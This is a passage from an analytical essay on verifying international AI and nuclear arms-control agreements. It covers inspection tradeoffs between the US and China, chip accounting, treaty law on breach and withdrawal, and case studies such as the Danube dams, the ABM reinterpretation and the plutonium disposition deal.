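Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. S is the benefit of the agreement that a cheating state would lose, G is how much better off a newly armed state is than one that faces punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight that states give to the next period. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the attempt is revealed either when it succeeds or when monitoring detects it. The right side is the expected gain. Detection must be more likely if arming is quick or very rewarding.

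Inspectors can raise τ to the necessary level, but their access also gives the monitoring state an advantage in any later conflict. The transparency requirement therefore sets a minimum for openness and the security requirement sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement will work, even though both states would gain from one.

Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss violations but never raises a false alarm. In the Bayes calculation, that would make q zero, and every interruption would prove a violation. Their model can explain why an honest state would refuse inspectors, but not how its partner could mistake a policy reversal for cheating.

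States have resisted inspections for reasons other than hiding banned weapons. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no weapons left to hide, because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to keep Germany militarily inferior. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which states could count through espionage.

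The same inspection can harm one state more than another. Coe and Vaynman compare a country that has a free press and civilian-owned sites with one where the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. Inspectors would learn few new secrets in the first country but might discover corruption, economic weakness or dissent within the army in the second. By this reasoning, China would reveal more than the United States under identical rules.

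AI makes the comparison less one-sided. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. He notes that a single computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so inspectors could see state secrets even at a privately owned cluster. They might also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute and how a leading laboratory organises its work. The country with the better laboratories has more of this knowledge to protect. China would probably reveal more political and military secrets, and the United States more technical ones.

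Daley thinks that fear of spying and doubt about compliance can reinforce each other. A state that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves its partner less certain that it is complying. The partner's domestic critics then demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better analysis can make this worse, because software that detects a forbidden run can also extract other information from the same data. Governments must decide for themselves how much doubt to accept. Seismologists did not set the numbers of inspections proposed for a nuclear test ban in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven.

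Both states bear the burden of proving that nothing happened. Harack and colleagues point out that a government can show its laws and examples of their enforcement, but would have great difficulty showing that it isn't secretly acting against them. They suggest declaring sites and activities, searching separately for anything left undeclared, and accounting for a limited resource such as chips. The more chips a state can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be, provided nobody is making chips in secret.

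Accounting for chips is harder on the country that has more of them. A state that accounts for 95 per cent of its million chips leaves 50,000 unexplained, while a rival that accounts for the same share of 100,000 leaves only 5,000. To rule out a hidden project using more than 5,000 chips, the larger state would have to be more open than its rival and account for 99.5 per cent of its chips.

### Making a charge stick

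A powerful enough state can hurt another by accusing it without proof. After China opened its economy in the late 1970s, it became more vulnerable to American sanctions. Gallagher describes how China gradually came to avoid controversial nuclear exports when the likely cost of sanctions for alleged violations exceeded the profit. An American accusation could therefore cost China money before anyone had settled whether it was true. Power can also determine which side has to open its sites to inspection. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted inspections that the United States did not.

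Exposure to accusation also depends on who owns the evidence. During the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s, China wanted the international monitoring system to include imaging satellites. The United States considered them an unnecessary expense because it already had its own. Gallagher connects China's position to its concern that a few countries had advanced intelligence services while most would depend on the shared system. Countries without their own evidence must decide whether to believe the accuser.

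However, even a state that has secret evidence of a violation may find it hard to use. Coe and Vaynman note that revealing the evidence can damage the state's ability to detect later violations. If the state keeps it secret, other countries may see only an accusation and a denial. The United States has accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test, and Newsday quotes the Chinese ambassador Jian Shen calling the accusation "completely unfounded" and a pretext for American testing.

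China can document American reversals more easily than the United States can document Chinese ones, because Washington publishes its reversals and China does not need satellites to detect them. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, criticises "a certain country" for repeatedly adjusting its nuclear policies and withdrawing from agreements. But a published withdrawal proves only that policy changed, and the United States can reply that it had the right to leave or that the other side had already cheated.

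Such replies may not persuade anyone who already distrusts the accuser. China treated the American withdrawal from the 1987 missile treaty as the real offence, despite Russia's violation. War on the Rocks reports that officials in Beijing dismissed American allegations of Russian cheating as a pretext for leaving, and the Tribune's *China Reaffirms Its Opaque Nuclear Posture* faults China's white paper for not mentioning that Russia was already violating the treaty.

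### China's case against full transparency

Chinese strategists tend to see arms control as a tool of the stronger party, according to The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020). A weak state that reveals its forces may show a strong one where to strike, while the strong state can reveal more with less risk. The argument was most convincing when China's nuclear arsenal was very small. Brookings' *Chinese Perspectives on Strategic Stability Engagement with the United States* explains that China then relied on "quantitative ambiguity", or uncertainty about how many weapons it had, to help its arsenal survive a first strike.

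The early Cold War offers some support for the Chinese view. President Eisenhower's Open Skies plan would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other from the air. War on the Rocks observes that the Americans stood to gain a great deal of intelligence from the plan at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding weakness.

Gallagher finds that China's security experts regard verification as an integral part of arms control treaties, although China may refuse the same measures outside a binding agreement. In the test-ban talks, China accepted on-site inspections but wanted stricter rules for starting them, because it feared that powerful countries would use them for spying. China might therefore allow less access under an AI agreement that is only a political commitment than under a treaty.

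The two governments also want to know different things. Americans usually ask about capabilities, such as the number and location of weapons. The State Council Information Office, which issued the white paper, says transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions and policies has the most practical value today. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* interprets this as a refusal to reveal more about the capabilities and locations of China's nuclear forces. If the refusal extended to AI, it would seriously obstruct verification, for which Harack and colleagues consider chip locations very useful. They also expect militaries to want to hide those locations.

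This difference affects how each side would react to a reversal. If China mainly wants to know American intentions, a new president who cancels a declared policy takes away much of what China thought it had gained, even if American companies carry on as before. The United States gets little reassurance from a Chinese policy, even one unchanged for decades, if it can't check whether China follows it.

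China's case for nuclear secrecy weakens as the country grows stronger, because secrecy can protect a weak state from attack but encourages a growing power's rivals to plan for the worst. In 2020, according to the South China Morning Post, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, Fu Cong, defended "a certain degree of ambiguity" about warhead numbers by pointing to American hostility and the much larger American arsenal. The Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads rose from a little over 200 that year to more than 600 by 2024. China still claims in the white paper that it has the most stable and predictable policy of any nuclear state. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Tribune that Beijing seems to severely underestimate the importance of transparency as reassurance.

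### The American case for suspicion

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, U.S. courts and agencies would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also consider meaningful verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see.

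Their point about the law is only partly right. American companies would probably obey a reporting rule while it lasted, so the law gives a partner some protection against companies ignoring the rule, but a president can cancel it. The 2023 reporting order lasted less than fifteen months. Their point about verification is strong for how a model is used but weaker for how it is trained. Daley describes a very large training run as a reasonably visible industrial event that needs chips, power and coordination and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

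Dodge and Hochberg cite China's record on trade agreements as evidence of Beijing's intentions, along with comparisons to Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Both of those governments cheated, but that is weak evidence about China. China's record on arms control is mixed. Gallagher notes that it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on the first possible day, but that major questions remained about whether it kept its promises to restrict missile exports.

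Past conduct and secrecy should affect an American judgement in different ways. A record of broken promises is a reason to raise p, the chance of a violation before considering new evidence. Secrecy mainly lowers a, the chance that a violation would be detected. Secrecy therefore justifies asking for more monitoring, but it is evidence of cheating only if states that cheat are more secretive than honest states in the same position. Iraq's behaviour shows that an honest government can have strong reasons to hide things.

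Suppose China's record persuades an American official to raise p from 0.10 to 0.30 for the closed state in the table. The chance of a violation after an interruption rises from 0.40 to 0.72. After a quarter without an interruption, the chance is still 0.24. An official who also considers a missed violation nine times as bad as a false charge would accuse China in every quarter, so other governments could learn nothing about China's conduct from the accusations.

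## How treaty law treats a reversal

Treaty law gives governments a way to judge such charges that depends less on mutual suspicion. A legal adviser in State B would first check whether State A owed the missing report, then whether anything had released A from that duty, and only then advise on a response.

Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties, including China and Russia. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, so the Convention would not govern a treaty between the United States and China. Many of its rules bind both countries anyway as custom, the law that forms when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice, in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), held that the rules on breach,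 impossibility and changed circumstances reflect custom in many respects. American and Chinese lawyers would therefore rely on much the same rules, though they could dispute the Convention's exact time limits.

### From the promise to the exit

Two articles of the Vienna Convention matter most for a policy reversal (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify a failure to perform. A's new president may have had every right under A's constitution to revoke the reporting order, but A cannot use this as a defence against B. A would also struggle to argue that the old president had no power to make the promise. Article 46 allows this argument only if the old president broke a fundamental domestic rule so plainly that any state acting in good faith would have noticed.

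A might argue instead that it owed no report under the treaty's terms. Article 31 requires states to give the words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The states' later practice also counts if it shows they agree on the meaning. Suppose A and B disagree about whether two rounds of training on the same model count as one run or two. If both had added such rounds together in their first six reports, and each knew the other did, B could cite the reports as evidence of an agreed meaning. If the reports gave only totals, they would prove little, because neither state would have known how the other was counting.

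If A did owe the report, it may still have been able to leave the treaty. Article 54 lets a state leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows A to leave only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, A must give at least twelve months' notice, so it would owe B four more reports. A can't normally drop the reports and keep the rest of the treaty, because under Article 44 a right to leave covers the whole treaty unless the parties agree otherwise.

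Under Article 57, suspension also requires either a treaty term that allows it or the parties' consent. While a treaty is suspended, the parties must not obstruct its resumption. If A disbanded the office that compiles the reports, B could argue that A had obstructed resumption.

The Convention also lets a state act without its partner's consent on certain grounds. Under Article 60, B may suspend or end a two-party treaty if A commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty without a legal ground or violating a provision essential to its purpose. One late report probably would not qualify, but an announcement that A will send no more reports probably would. If B knows of the breach and carries on without objecting, it can lose the right to rely on it under Article 45.

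A government short of money might plead impossibility under Article 61, but this ground requires the permanent loss of something indispensable to the treaty. The International Court of Justice notes that the states drafting the Convention considered extending the ground to serious financial difficulties and decided not to. They accepted that such difficulties might excuse a missed payment, but not that a state could use them to end or suspend the treaty. A would therefore still be bound by its promise if its legislature refused to fund its reporting office.

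The legal ground closest to a policy reversal is a fundamental change of circumstances, which Russia invoked in 2016 when it suspended an agreement on plutonium. Under Article 62, the parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies this test to a treaty that limits the compute used in training. He thinks the test might be met if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. That would certainly undermine the bargain, but the parties could hardly claim that the change was unforeseen if their negotiators had already considered the possibility.

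A state that relies on one of these grounds must notify its partners in writing, with reasons. Under Article 65 it must then usually wait at least three months, and if a partner objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one within twelve months of the objection, either can request conciliation under Article 66. The five conciliators have up to a year to report, and their report is not binding. If every step took as long as the Convention allows, B would wait about two and a half years for a recommendation, during which A could miss ten reports. China, however, has opted out of Article 66.

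Article 68 allows a state to revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect, so a new government could cancel its predecessor's exit. A state that gave no notice can still raise a ground for leaving the treaty when its partner accuses it of a violation.

### Hungary, Czechoslovakia and the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both under communist rule, agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. A dam at Dunakiliti in Hungary would divert the river into a canal on the Czechoslovak side, where a power station at Gabčíkovo would release the water in surges when demand peaked. A second Hungarian dam, downstream at Nagymaros, would even out the surges and generate more power. The two states would share the costs and electricity equally, and their treaty had no exit clause.

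Many Hungarians came to oppose the project on environmental grounds. In February 1989 Hungary agreed to finish the project ahead of schedule, but it suspended work at Nagymaros in May and abandoned the dam there in October. The political system was changing in both countries, and in spring 1990 a new Hungarian government called the whole project a mistake. Czechoslovakia's president also disliked it, but pointed out that the Gabčíkovo power station already existed.

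In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building a substitute, known as Variant C, entirely on its own territory. Hungary tried to negotiate a halt, and on 19 May 1992 gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. That October Czechoslovakia dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal.

Hungary pleaded necessity to justify stopping work on the dams in 1989, arguing that they threatened the region's environment and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted that these were essential interests but found the danger too uncertain to count as imminent. It also found that Hungary could have dealt with the danger in other ways, such as by dropping gravel into the riverbed or purifying river water for Budapest. And Hungary had helped to create the situation, having asked to speed up the work only three months before suspending it.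 Even a successful plea would have excused Hungary only while the necessity lasted, because necessity does not end a treaty.

Hungary also argued that changed circumstances justified ending the treaty in 1992. It said that the treaty had been a vehicle for "socialist integration", which no longer existed, and that both countries had since moved to a market economy. The treaty's purposes were to produce electricity, control floods and improve navigation. The Court agreed that politics had mattered in 1977, but found that the old political and economic systems were not linked closely enough to those purposes to have been an essential basis of consent. It also found that the project's profitability had not fallen enough to make the obligations radically different. The Court rejected Hungary's argument about new environmental knowledge too, because the treaty's articles on water quality and nature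 let the parties adapt the project as they learned more.

The collapse of communism did not release Hungary from its treaty, so an ordinary election is very unlikely to release State A. The result might differ for a treaty with a political purpose, such as an alliance against a government that has since fallen.

The Court also rejected Hungary's claim of impossibility, partly because the joint project had failed through Hungary's own refusal to build its share. Hungary's complaint about Variant C came too early, because Czechoslovakia was only preparing to divert the river when Hungary gave notice and did not break the treaty until it diverted the river five months later. Similarly, under a limit on training, B might watch A build a data centre large enough for a forbidden run and have no breach to complain of until the run began, unless the treaty also restricted construction.

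Czechoslovakia had a strong grievance because it had already spent vast sums and its nearly finished power station stood idle, but it still lost on Variant C. Slovakia, which inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split in 1993, argued that Variant C was the closest it could get to carrying out the treaty without Hungary. The Court answered that the treaty was for a jointly owned and jointly run system, which neither state could operate alone. Slovakia also argued that Czechoslovakia had a duty to limit its losses. The Court held that such a duty could affect compensation but could not make an unlawful act lawful.

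Slovakia argued as a fallback that Variant C was a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop breaking the law. Czechoslovakia had met some of the conditions, since Hungary had acted unlawfully and Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But taking control of a shared river was out of proportion to the injury.

The treaty therefore remained in force between two states that had both broken it. According to the Court's press release, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), each had to compensate the other and negotiate in good faith over how to achieve the treaty's aims. The Court did not insist that the Nagymaros dam be built, because it no longer served a purpose. The judgment came eight years after Hungary stopped work, and a court that slow would be little use in a dispute over training runs that last a few months.

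### Changing a duty without amending the text

A government can also stay in a treaty and announce a new interpretation of the same text. The United States did this in 1985 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which it and the Soviet Union had given up nationwide defences against nuclear missiles. For thirteen years American governments had taken the treaty to ban developing and testing space-based defences, including any that used new technologies. President Reagan wanted to build such a defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". That October his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, disclosed in a television interview that the administration now believed the treaty allowed it to develop and test one.

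In *The Treaty Power* (1989), Joe Biden and John Ritch give a hostile account of what followed. Biden, then a senator, led part of the opposition, and Ritch worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. They trace the new reading to Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, who said the secret negotiating record showed no Soviet agreement to a ban on testing the new technologies. Sofaer also argued that a president was not bound by much of what earlier officials had told the Senate when asking it to approve a treaty. The chief of the Soviet general staff called the new reading a "deliberate deceit".

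The case for the old reading was stronger. Sofaer had to withdraw his account of what officials told the Senate in 1972, and blamed the mistake on young lawyers on his staff. Richard Nixon, who had signed the treaty, said the Senate had received the narrow interpretation. The new reading still had serious defenders. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* concludes that both the treaty and its record supported the president. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, which presents a study by the Senate committee's minority staff, asserts that the Soviets had always considered the disputed tests lawful for themselves.

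The secret record did not settle the argument. According to a senator's article in The New York Review of Books, Sofaer and his main opponent, Senator Sam Nunn, each believed that it supported his own side. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention gives such material only a supporting role, mainly when the text is unclear or leads to an absurd result, and the United States could not change its obligations to the Soviet Union by rereading its own memos.

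The United States adopted the new reading of its duty before acting on it. The Heritage Foundation noted that work on Star Wars had so far kept to the restrictive reading. In 1987 the Senate voted 58 to 38 to ban spending on tests that would violate that reading, according to Northern Star's *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded 'Star Wars' testing*. If the tests had gone ahead, the Soviets would have seen a breach, while the Americans would have said they were keeping the treaty. President Clinton's administration formally returned to the restrictive reading in 1993.

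In 1988, the Senate tried to prevent a repeat by attaching a condition to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The condition, which passed by 72 votes to 27, required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it when the Senate gave its consent. The text would be the first evidence of that understanding, followed by authoritative statements from the president's officials. A president who wanted a different interpretation would need either a statute or the Senate's consent to a new treaty or protocol. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty* describes the vote as settling a partisan dispute, but Reagan wrote to the Senate two weeks later that such a condition could not alter anyone's powers under the Constitution.

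A condition like this would give the other state in an AI agreement some protection, because a president would find it harder to redefine a "training run" quietly. But it is American domestic law, and a foreign government can't enforce it. It also doesn't cover promises that never go to the Senate.

### Who decides when no court can

Hungary applied to the International Court of Justice on the day Czechoslovakia began closing off the Danube, but acknowledged that the Court had no jurisdiction. The Court heard the case only because Hungary and Slovakia later agreed to bring it. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, and neither is likely to invite foreign judges to examine its AI programmes.

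Without a court, each state judges for itself whether the other has complied, and acts on that judgement at its own risk. B could suspend the treaty for a material breach, which would release both states from performing it. Or it could keep the treaty in force and take a countermeasure, such as withholding its own report until A resumed reporting. Before taking a countermeasure, B would have to ask A to stop the violation or make up for it. The countermeasure would also have to be proportionate and designed to bring A back into compliance, which generally means that B must be able to reverse it.

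Withholding a report of the same kind would probably pass this test, because B could hand over the missing figures as soon as A did. Publishing A's confidential figures would be much harder to defend, since B could not make them secret again. But states do not have to match an injury exactly. In 1978 France stopped an American airline from flying passengers on to Paris after a change of plane in London, and the United States prepared to bar some French flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators found the American response not clearly disproportionate.

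B's greatest risk is being wrong about whether A broke the treaty. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and clarifies legal rules, warned that a state taking countermeasures does so at its own risk if the other state turns out to have done nothing unlawful. If B took countermeasures after A had validly left the treaty, or after B's officials had mislaid a report A sent, B would be the one in breach, even if its mistake was honest. This raises F, the harm done by treating an honest partner as a cheat, so B should be surer before it acts.

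Finke expects that, if the great powers cannot shut down each other's AI systems, their main reason to keep an AI agreement will be the damage that violating it would do to their reputations. Legal rules can still affect how severe that damage is. Other governments that cannot inspect A's data centres can read a treaty and see whether A gave the required notice.

### Promises that are not legally binding

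The Vienna Convention covers only agreements that are in writing, between states, and governed by international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, whatever they call it, so a memorandum can be a binding treaty and a document titled "agreement" may create no legal duty. When the Senate approved START II, a US-Russian nuclear treaty, it specified in one of its conditions that certain exchanged letters had the same force as treaty obligations, according to the Congressional Record. Occasionally a government can bind itself through public statements alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because the court found that France had intended to be bound.

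A state that abandons a political commitment does not breach a legal obligation. If A had promised its reports only in a summit statement, it could stop them at any time without notice. B could stop its own just as freely, without having to satisfy the rules on countermeasures. B could still accuse A of bad faith for breaking its word.

Under a treaty, it usually makes no difference to the finding of a breach whether A forgot a report, changed its policy or wanted to hide a training run. Under a political commitment, B's case would depend mostly on A's motives. B would want to know whether A ever meant to keep the promise, when it changed its mind and whether it concealed the change. Bad faith is harder to prove than a missing report because most of the evidence would be inside A's government.

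### States A and B under each kind of agreement

The table compares B's position after the missing report under each kind of agreement. The treaty in this comparison has no exit clause, and A has given no notice.

| | Binding treaty | Summit statement |
|---|---|---|
| Could A lawfully stop at once? | No, unless B agreed | Yes |
| Does A's election or decree excuse it? | No | A needs no legal excuse, though B may still find the reason unconvincing |
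| What must B show? | That a report was due and A did not send it | That A acted dishonestly, if B alleges bad faith |
| What may B do? | Withhold its own report as a countermeasure, or suspend the treaty if the breach is material | Stop its own reports immediately |
| What does B risk? | Breaking the treaty itself if it misjudges the facts or overreacts | Losing A's cooperation, and its own reputation if the charge looks unfair |

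B has a much better legal case under the treaty, because A must collect the figures even though it may choose how. But a finding of breach would not show whether A is secretly training a large model, and other governments may assume that it is.

Under the summit statement, A can truthfully reply that it had no legal duty. That protects A from being called a lawbreaker, whether it acted honestly or cheated.

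If the treaty included a right to leave, an honest A could better show that its policy had really changed by giving notice and continuing to send accurate reports until the notice period ended. A government that wanted to hide a training run during those months could not do the same, because it would have to disclose the run or send B a false report. The honest government would suffer politically at home, however, because it would have to keep the unpopular order in force until its last report was due.

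## Two nuclear agreements in which a reversal became a charge of breach

The United States changed its policy on two nuclear agreements, and both changes led to charges of breach. In 2016 President Obama's administration proposed a cheaper way to dispose of plutonium than the one it had agreed with Russia. In 2018 President Trump took the United States out of a deal that limited Iran's enrichment of uranium. Both decisions were public, so the governments argued about what the agreements allowed and, in Iran's case, about who had broken the deal first.

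### Thirty-four tonnes each

In 2000 the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium that they no longer needed for defence. The combined amount was enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016). They settled on burning it in nuclear reactors as mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, which is made by mixing plutonium oxide with uranium oxide. The reactor consumes some of the plutonium and turns part of the rest into heavier forms less suited to weapons. The used fuel is also too radioactive to steal or handle easily.

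The US State Department's text of the *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* defines when plutonium counts as disposed of. Each fuel assembly from an ordinary American reactor must carry a unique identifier and must have produced at least 20,000 megawatt-days of heat per tonne of heavy metal. Thirty years later, it must still give off at least one sievert of radiation an hour at a distance of one metre. A person who stood there for five hours would probably receive a fatal dose. Each country was to work up to disposing of at least 1.3 tonnes a year, a rate at which 34 tonnes would take about 26 years. The target date for both to start was 2018.

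Each country had changed its method before, with the other's consent. Russia originally planned to use ordinary reactors, and a 2010 protocol let it use fast-neutron reactors instead, which suited its plans for civilian nuclear power. The United States dropped its plan to mix some of its plutonium with highly radioactive waste and chose MOX alone, according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication on nuclear policy.

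### A cheaper method

The American fuel plant, at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, cost far more than the Energy Department had planned. By autumn 2016 the department had spent $4.6 billion, close to its 2007 estimate for the whole plant. It now expected to spend $17.1 billion in total and finish in 2048, according to Physics Today's *Russia abandons plutonium destruction pact with US* (2016). The contractor estimated $10 billion and 2029. Low annual funding was part of the reason. The department assumed it would get $350 million a year, but calculated that with more than $1 billion a year for four years it could finish in seven years for $11.8 billion. Estimates for the whole programme, including decades of operation, rose from $30 billion to between $50 billion and $60 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation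 Cooperation*.

The administration began looking for alternatives in 2013. In its February 2016 budget proposal, it asked Congress to end the project and switch to "dilute and dispose". Workers would mix the plutonium with a secret inert material, seal it in containers and bury it in a repository in New Mexico. The Energy Department said it could do this decades sooner and at much lower cost.

Congress refused to cancel the plant. When the administration had earlier tried to put it on standby, Congress instead provided $345 million for 2015 and $340 million for 2016 to continue construction. That was enough to prevent cancellation but far too little to finish the plant quickly. South Carolina's members led the resistance, and Senator Lindsey Graham often cited the need to honour the agreement with Russia. When President Putin complained about the new method in April 2016, supporters of the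 plant used his complaint as another reason to keep building, according to *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts. A foreign leader's accusation thus helped one side in a domestic budget fight, as in Putnam's game at two tables.

### Telling Russia and asking Russia

Article III of the agreement allows disposal in reactors or by "any other methods that may be agreed by the Parties in writing". The United States therefore needed Russia's written consent before it could count diluted plutonium towards its 34 tonnes. American officials had long acknowledged this requirement, according to Physics Today. An expert team reviewing the options for the Energy Department in 2015 thought that dilution met the requirements for permanent disposal, but warned that the Russians would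 have to agree and that the decision would be "as much political as technical" (quoted in *Russia Suspends Bilateral Agreement with United States Disposal of Weapons-Grade Plutonium*, 2017).

The agreement also contained a procedure for such a change. A country that wanted to use different facilities had to notify the other at least 90 days ahead and include a detailed plan for meeting its obligation. Either country could call a meeting of a joint commission within 21 days, but the commission could decide only by consensus.

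Russia said the United States had not consulted it. Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary responsible for arms control, replied in October 2016 that the United States had been transparent with Russian officials about its debate over the method. Both statements could be true, because a government can keep its partner informed for years without asking for consent. Reif reports that formal talks on the new method had not begun because Russia was waiting to see whether Congress would insist on MOX. Russia had little reason to bargain over a plan that Congress might reject. The United States could still have asked for conditional consent, and it would then have had a written request to show when Russia complained.

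Russia also objected to dilution as a method because it leaves the plutonium weapons-grade, so anyone who dug it up and separated it chemically could use it in a bomb. The United States did not deny that recovery was possible, but argued that the technical effort and cost would be prohibitive. Some American experts suggested meeting the objection by blending in lower-grade plutonium, which would change the material irreversibly.

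Russia was right that dilution is easier to undo than burning, but a country can also extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The agreement therefore forbids either side to do so until it has disposed of its 34 tonnes. It left the two governments to judge together how difficult recovery must be for a disposal method to comply.

### Russia's suspension

Putin suspended the agreement by decree on 3 October 2016. The decree cited unfriendly American actions that threatened strategic stability, a fundamental change of circumstances, and the "inability" of the United States to carry out its obligations. A bill he sent to parliament the same day set conditions for Russia's return. The United States would have to lift its sanctions over Ukraine, pay Russia for the damage they had done, and reduce its forces in countries that had joined NATO since 2000. TASS's *Russia may restart plutonium deal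 if US cancels Magnitsky Act* also lists the repeal of that act, a 2012 American law that punishes Russian officials for human rights abuses, as a condition.

None of these conditions concerned plutonium. Even if Congress had immediately funded the MOX plant in full, Russia's law would have kept the agreement suspended. The timing also suggests that wider disputes played a part, since Putin acted a few hours before the United States broke off talks with Russia on the war in Syria.

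Russia nevertheless had a valid legal point about consent. If the United States had buried diluted plutonium and counted it towards the 34 tonnes without Russia's agreement, it would have broken Article III. But by October 2016 it had only proposed to do so, and Congress was still paying for the plant. Hungary's complaint about Variant C had failed because it was premature in the same way.

Russia had a better argument about delay. Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian diplomat, told the UN General Assembly that the plant was only two-thirds finished and that American experts thought it would take another 20 to 30 years to start disposal as agreed. Article IV obliged each country to take "all reasonable steps" to finish the necessary facilities as soon as possible. A government that asks its legislature to cancel a facility is arguably not doing that. The United States could answer that the dates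 were only targets and that Article IX made each country's activities "subject to the availability of appropriated funds". By agreeing to that clause, Russia had accepted that Congress could slow the work.

Russia's weakest argument was that circumstances had changed. It said that American actions had transformed the situation in which it signed the agreement, and that suspension was a reciprocal measure consistent with the Vienna Convention. But sanctions and NATO deployments did not make it harder to burn plutonium in a Russian reactor. The agreement allowed Russia to suspend its work if the United States ended its financial aid for Russian disposal and did not resume it within 90 days, but Russia's decree relied on other grounds.

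The US government treated the suspension as a political gesture. Thomas Countryman, then acting under secretary for arms control, called it "a fit of diplomatic pique that has little practical consequence" in an interview with ExchangeMonitor. Russia promised in the decree to keep the plutonium out of weapons, and it had not abandoned its disposal programme, which is evidence against a hidden violation. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that even if both countries disposed of the material separately, they would lose the agreement's verification provisions. The United States would then have to rely on Russia's own account of what it had done with the plutonium.

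### Neither side in violation

In April 2018 the State Department reported that "neither side is in violation" of the agreement, although both had missed the target of starting that year. ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018) notes that the department had raised concerns with Moscow about what it called Russia's "purported suspension". The United States was judging its own conduct, so the finding does little to clear it. The finding about Russia is more credible, because American officials had good reason to accuse Russia if they thought they could.

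Six months later the Energy Department cancelled the MOX plant. The United States now intended to bury the plutonium without Russia's written consent, which gave Russia's charge more substance than it had in 2016, but by then the two governments had stopped working together on the agreement. In May 2025 Trump changed American policy again, ordering a halt to most of the dilution programme and telling the Energy Department to offer the plutonium to industry as fuel for advanced reactors. That was closer to what Russia had wanted, although the agreement would still have required Russia's approval for any new type of reactor.

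Russia still withdrew from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. Parliament passed a law denouncing it in October 2025, and Putin signed the law on 27 October. TASS's *State Duma to vote on bill denouncing plutonium disposal agreement with US* lists the American change of disposal method among the reasons for the earlier suspension. The note accompanying the bill also listed sanctions, American support for Ukraine and the expansion of NATO. The promise not to use the plutonium for military purposes appears to remain in force, because the new law does not revoke the 2016 decree that contains it, according to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025).

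The State Department announced in July 2011 that the treaty had entered into force, but IPFM says it never did, because Russia's ratification law was to take effect only after official publication, and Russia never published it. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because the two countries had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally from the day they signed it. But an American lawyer who wanted to accuse Russia of leaving unlawfully would first have to argue about whether Russia had been bound by a treaty in force or only by the agreement to apply it provisionally.

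### What Iran and its partners promised

Iran made its nuclear deal in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For fifteen years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, below the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It would stop enriching at its underground Fordow site for the same period. For ten years it would use only about 5,000 of its older centrifuges to enrich uranium. In return, the others would lift or suspend their sanctions over its nuclear programme.

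The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment. Nobody signed it, and Obama did not submit it to the Senate, where he lacked the votes for a treaty. The American sanctions laws remained in place, and presidents suspended the sanctions by signing waivers that expired after 120 or 180 days. A president could therefore end American compliance by not signing the next waiver.

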